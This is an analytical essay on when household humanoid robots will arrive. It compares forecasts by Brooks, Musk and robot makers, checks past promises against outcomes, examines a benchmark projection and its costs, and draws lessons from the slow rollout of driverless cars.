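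On the same panel, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said that a 99 percent success rate would leave Amazon with 135 million problems a year, so it aims for 99.999 percent. A home robot doing 20 chores a day at that rate would fail about once every 14 years, and only dangerous chores need reliability close to that.

Rodney Brooks has made the most carefully dated sceptical forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, would not exist as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, as an expensive product before 2030, or as an affordable one before 2035. In 2025 he added that the dexterity of robots in use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* repeats the prediction but says that dexterity may improve markedly. It does not define "pathetic", so people could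 still disagree in 2036 about whether he was right.

Brooks's 2018 dates are also the earliest he thought possible rather than dates he thought likely, so an expensive robot that reached homes in 2030 would not contradict him. By the summer of 2026, however, he thought those dates were too early.

Brooks expects successful robots to take many specialised forms, often with wheels, but still be called "humanoids". Some people who sell household robots are just as cautious. Brooks quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company Weave makes the laundry-folding Isaac 0, comparing today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer that was the right idea too early. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said in January 2026 that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful.

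| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Kind of robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | October 2025 | Private deliveries in 2026 | Assisted product |
| Adcock, Figure | November 2026 | Hours of chores in any home by about May 2027 (a hope) | Chore robot |
| Musk, Tesla | December 2026 | In homes in roughly a year | Not specified |
| Huang, NVIDIA | January 2026 | Human-level ability in 2026 | General servant |
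| Brooks | 2018 | Expensive robot that can get around most homes, 2030 at the earliest | Needed for a chore robot |
| Brooks | 2025 | Dexterity far below human until after 2036 | General servant |
| Hurst, Agility | December 2026 | Chores at home in 20 to 30 years | Chore robot or general servant |

Only Adcock and Hurst appear to disagree directly, and they may be forecasting different things. Adcock means a robot that his own company can show working, while Hurst seems to mean one that ordinary people use.

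### Questions with fixed terms

Surveys and forecasting platforms avoid some of this confusion by fixing the wording in advance. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a machine would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median forecast was a 50 percent chance by about 2022. In Physical Intelligence's tests in late 2025, a robot folded more than 90 percent of T-shirts and shorts, but it had up to 200 seconds for each one. A shop assistant needs a fraction of that time, so the researchers were too optimistic, at least about speed.

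The forecasting site Metaculus's widely quoted date for the first general AI system is a poor guide to when robots will be able to do housework. To count, the system must be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, which a robot could do at a workbench without ever entering a home. The system also has to pass several tests that have nothing to do with robots.

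A better forecasting question about a chore robot would specify who chooses the homes, which chores count and how human interventions are scored. For example, forecasters could adapt Adcock's hope by asking whether, by the end of May 2027, a Figure robot will complete 90 percent of its chores over four hours in each of 30 homes chosen by an outside group, with every intervention counted as a failure.

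### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several promises about humanoids have already passed their dates or are about to.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2024: useful Optimus robots inside Tesla, then, he hoped, high production for other companies | 2025 and 2026 | Tesla now expects its first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
| 1X, March 2025: tests of NEO in a few hundred to a few thousand homes | End of 2025 | The first robots from its factory went to its own staff in 2026 |
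| Figure: useful work for days in an unseen home with minimal help | 2026 | 56 percent success on three short chores, and a hope of several hours by May 2027 |
| Huang: humanoids with human-level ability | 2026 | No published result comes close |

The Figure goal appears in *Figure's General Purpose Robot*. Since then, the company has reduced its stated aim from days of work to hours, and the date has moved back by about five months. Musk's dates slip in his other businesses too. In January 2026 he expected European and Chinese approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software in February, and in December he was hoping for approval that month, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). But regulators control those dates, so the delays are weak evidence about Tesla's engineering.

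Sceptics have also made mistakes. Benjie Holson thought the hardest of his 15 household tests were years away, but Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within months, by Scientific American's count. In January 2026 Brooks listed a dozen weaknesses of humanoids, including battery lives measured in minutes and a lack of practical work. By May, Figure's humanoids had sorted packages in shifts for more than eight days, and 1X says NEO's battery lasts about four hours.

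In the summer, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that demonstrations took place in "homes" that were really film sets, and that no laboratory had shown a robot able to cope with real ones. Weeks later, Figure's test in 30 rented homes addressed part of his objection. The robot did not have to climb stairs or work around a family, so the test does not refute his prediction about getting around any home.

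Sceptics have mostly been too late in predicting what robots can be shown to do, and optimists too early in predicting when customers will have one. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks attributes these errors to people confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. He thinks complex hardware takes decades to spread. When a reader objected that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in every earlier case had also believed their time was different.

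Brooks's argument applies well to the most ambitious sales forecasts. He cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10 percent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Makers worldwide now ship about 64,000 humanoids a year. Even if every one went to an American household from now on, annual shipments would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year for the total to reach 13 million by the end of 2030. If shipments doubled every year, it would take until 2033. If they grew 38 percent a year, the rate Brooks gives for SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches over eight years, it would take until about 2039.

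### Playground's projection

Playground makes the best quantitative case for rapid progress. It projects that if the pace since September 2026 held, the best language model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real-robot track within a year, up from one in ten now. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter of them.

Playground's index measures the odds that the leading system outscores π0, the best policy of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months over two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September.

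Converting the projected success rates into odds shows how much depends on this choice. Compared with a success rate of one in ten (odds of 1 to 9), a rate of one in four (1 to 3) has three times the odds, and a rate of nine in ten (9 to 1) has 81 times the odds. The middle rows of the table assume that the fast pace lasts for part of the year and the two-year pace then returns.

| Pace over the next 12 months | Odds multiplied by | Hardest tasks finished |
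|---|---|---|
| That of August 2025 to August 2026 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Two-year pace | 3 | 25% |
| Fast for 3 months, then two-year pace | 6.8 | 43% |
| Fast for 6 months, then two-year pace | 16 | 63% |
| Fast all year | 81 | 90% |

The fast pace is estimated from very little data. Playground's index rose about 380 points in three months, and 281 of those points came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released within eight days of each other. A trend line fitted two weeks earlier would have been much flatter. Policies built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

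The jump may still mark a lasting change. If laboratories have begun training their models to use robots, as Playground believes, they will probably keep doing so. But the first round of training on a neglected skill often brings the easiest gains, so the outcomes in the middle rows seem more likely than either extreme. They would still be remarkable progress for one year.

Even a 90 percent score on this benchmark would not make a robot ready for household chores. The tasks are separate and take place at a table, with no family walking past. At that rate, a robot without retries would complete a chore made of five such tasks about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* argues that robots are still fairly bad at fetching and placing objects around a home because researchers have turned to dexterity and narrower tasks. Its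 author helped build a benchmark for fetching and placing.

Cost is another obstacle. In the fast projection, each task takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12, so 20 tasks a day would cost $240. Playground counts only the savings from failing less often. If models also became ten times cheaper, the bill would be $24 a day, or about $730 a month, still more than NEO's subscription.

### The example of driverless cars

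Driverless cars are the closest precedent for a machine that worked in demonstrations long before it worked for customers. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2007 teams raced driverless cars through mock city streets in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after the talk and 13 years after the race.

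By this comparison, a similar service for household robots would arrive in 2043 if Berkeley's towel-folding robot of 2010 corresponds to the car near Munich, or in 2038 if Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests in three unfamiliar homes correspond to the race.

Rare situations were a major reason driverless cars took so long to arrive. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests piled up until stationary cars blocked junctions. Household robots that depend on remote operators could face a similar backlog if a faulty software update stopped thousands at once.

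Accidents also set back the self-driving industry. Cruise, an early leader, suspended its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It still relies on remote staff, and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" changed to fit what companies could deliver. The meaning of "household robot" could easily change in the same way, so that a robot that needs human help counts as the general servant that was promised.

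Brooks may have underestimated Tesla's taxi service. In January 2026 he dismissed it as a façade and said that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States. By December it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla staff still move stuck cars remotely.

A slow indoor robot has some advantages over a car. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 700 times the energy of a light humanoid falling over. A robot that is unsure what to do can usually stop and wait without blocking traffic, and most of its mistakes take a few minutes to tidy up. Its makers can also start with easy homes, such as tidy single-floor flats, much as Waymo started in Phoenix, which is sunny and has wide streets.

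In other ways the household robot's job is harder than the driverless car's. The robot has to handle most of the objects around it, including fragile ones, whereas a car only has to avoid them. Roads have lanes, signs and shared rules, but homes have no shared rules for where things are kept. A taxi also earns fares for most of the day, which cover the cost of remote staff more easily than a monthly subscription can. On balance, a chore robot for simple homes could plausibly arrive sooner after its first demonstrations than driverless taxis did. A general servant has no such advantage, because it also has to cook and work safely near children.

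### What could shorten the path

Self-driving cars could be a misleading precedent for household robots if AI systems do robotics research. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 51 tasks from a robotics engineer's work, including training a policy, estimating an object's position and designing a wheeled base. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. The agents were more evenly matched at training policies, which resembles ordinary machine-learning work. No model consistently made sound decisions in mechanical design, especially when a choice had delayed or indirect physical effects.

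AI research agents will therefore probably speed up progress on robot software more than on hands, motors and skin. Dong and colleagues reviewed systems in which an agent improves its own tools, training or simulated practice. They found that many get better this way, but very few also improve the process that produces the improvements, which would make progress self-reinforcing. They propose that agents practise in simulations that gradually become more realistic, then continue in the real world and use what happens there to correct the simulation.

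Robots will still need time for real practice. Physical Intelligence compares instructing a robot to explaining how to play the violin, which gives a student little more than a starting point. Suppose a chore robot needs three years of software research, followed by three years of hardware work, trials and factory building. Making the research ten times faster would cut the total from six years to 3.3, and speeding it up further could save only another few months.

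Large fleets could shorten the trials. Showing that a robot doesn't double a home's risk of water damage takes 73,000 flood-free days. 1X has taken 10,000 reservations, and that many robots could collect those days in about a week. If 1X delivers the robots and its customers accept the risk during the trial, it could use its assisted product to collect the evidence for a chore robot faster than any laboratory could.
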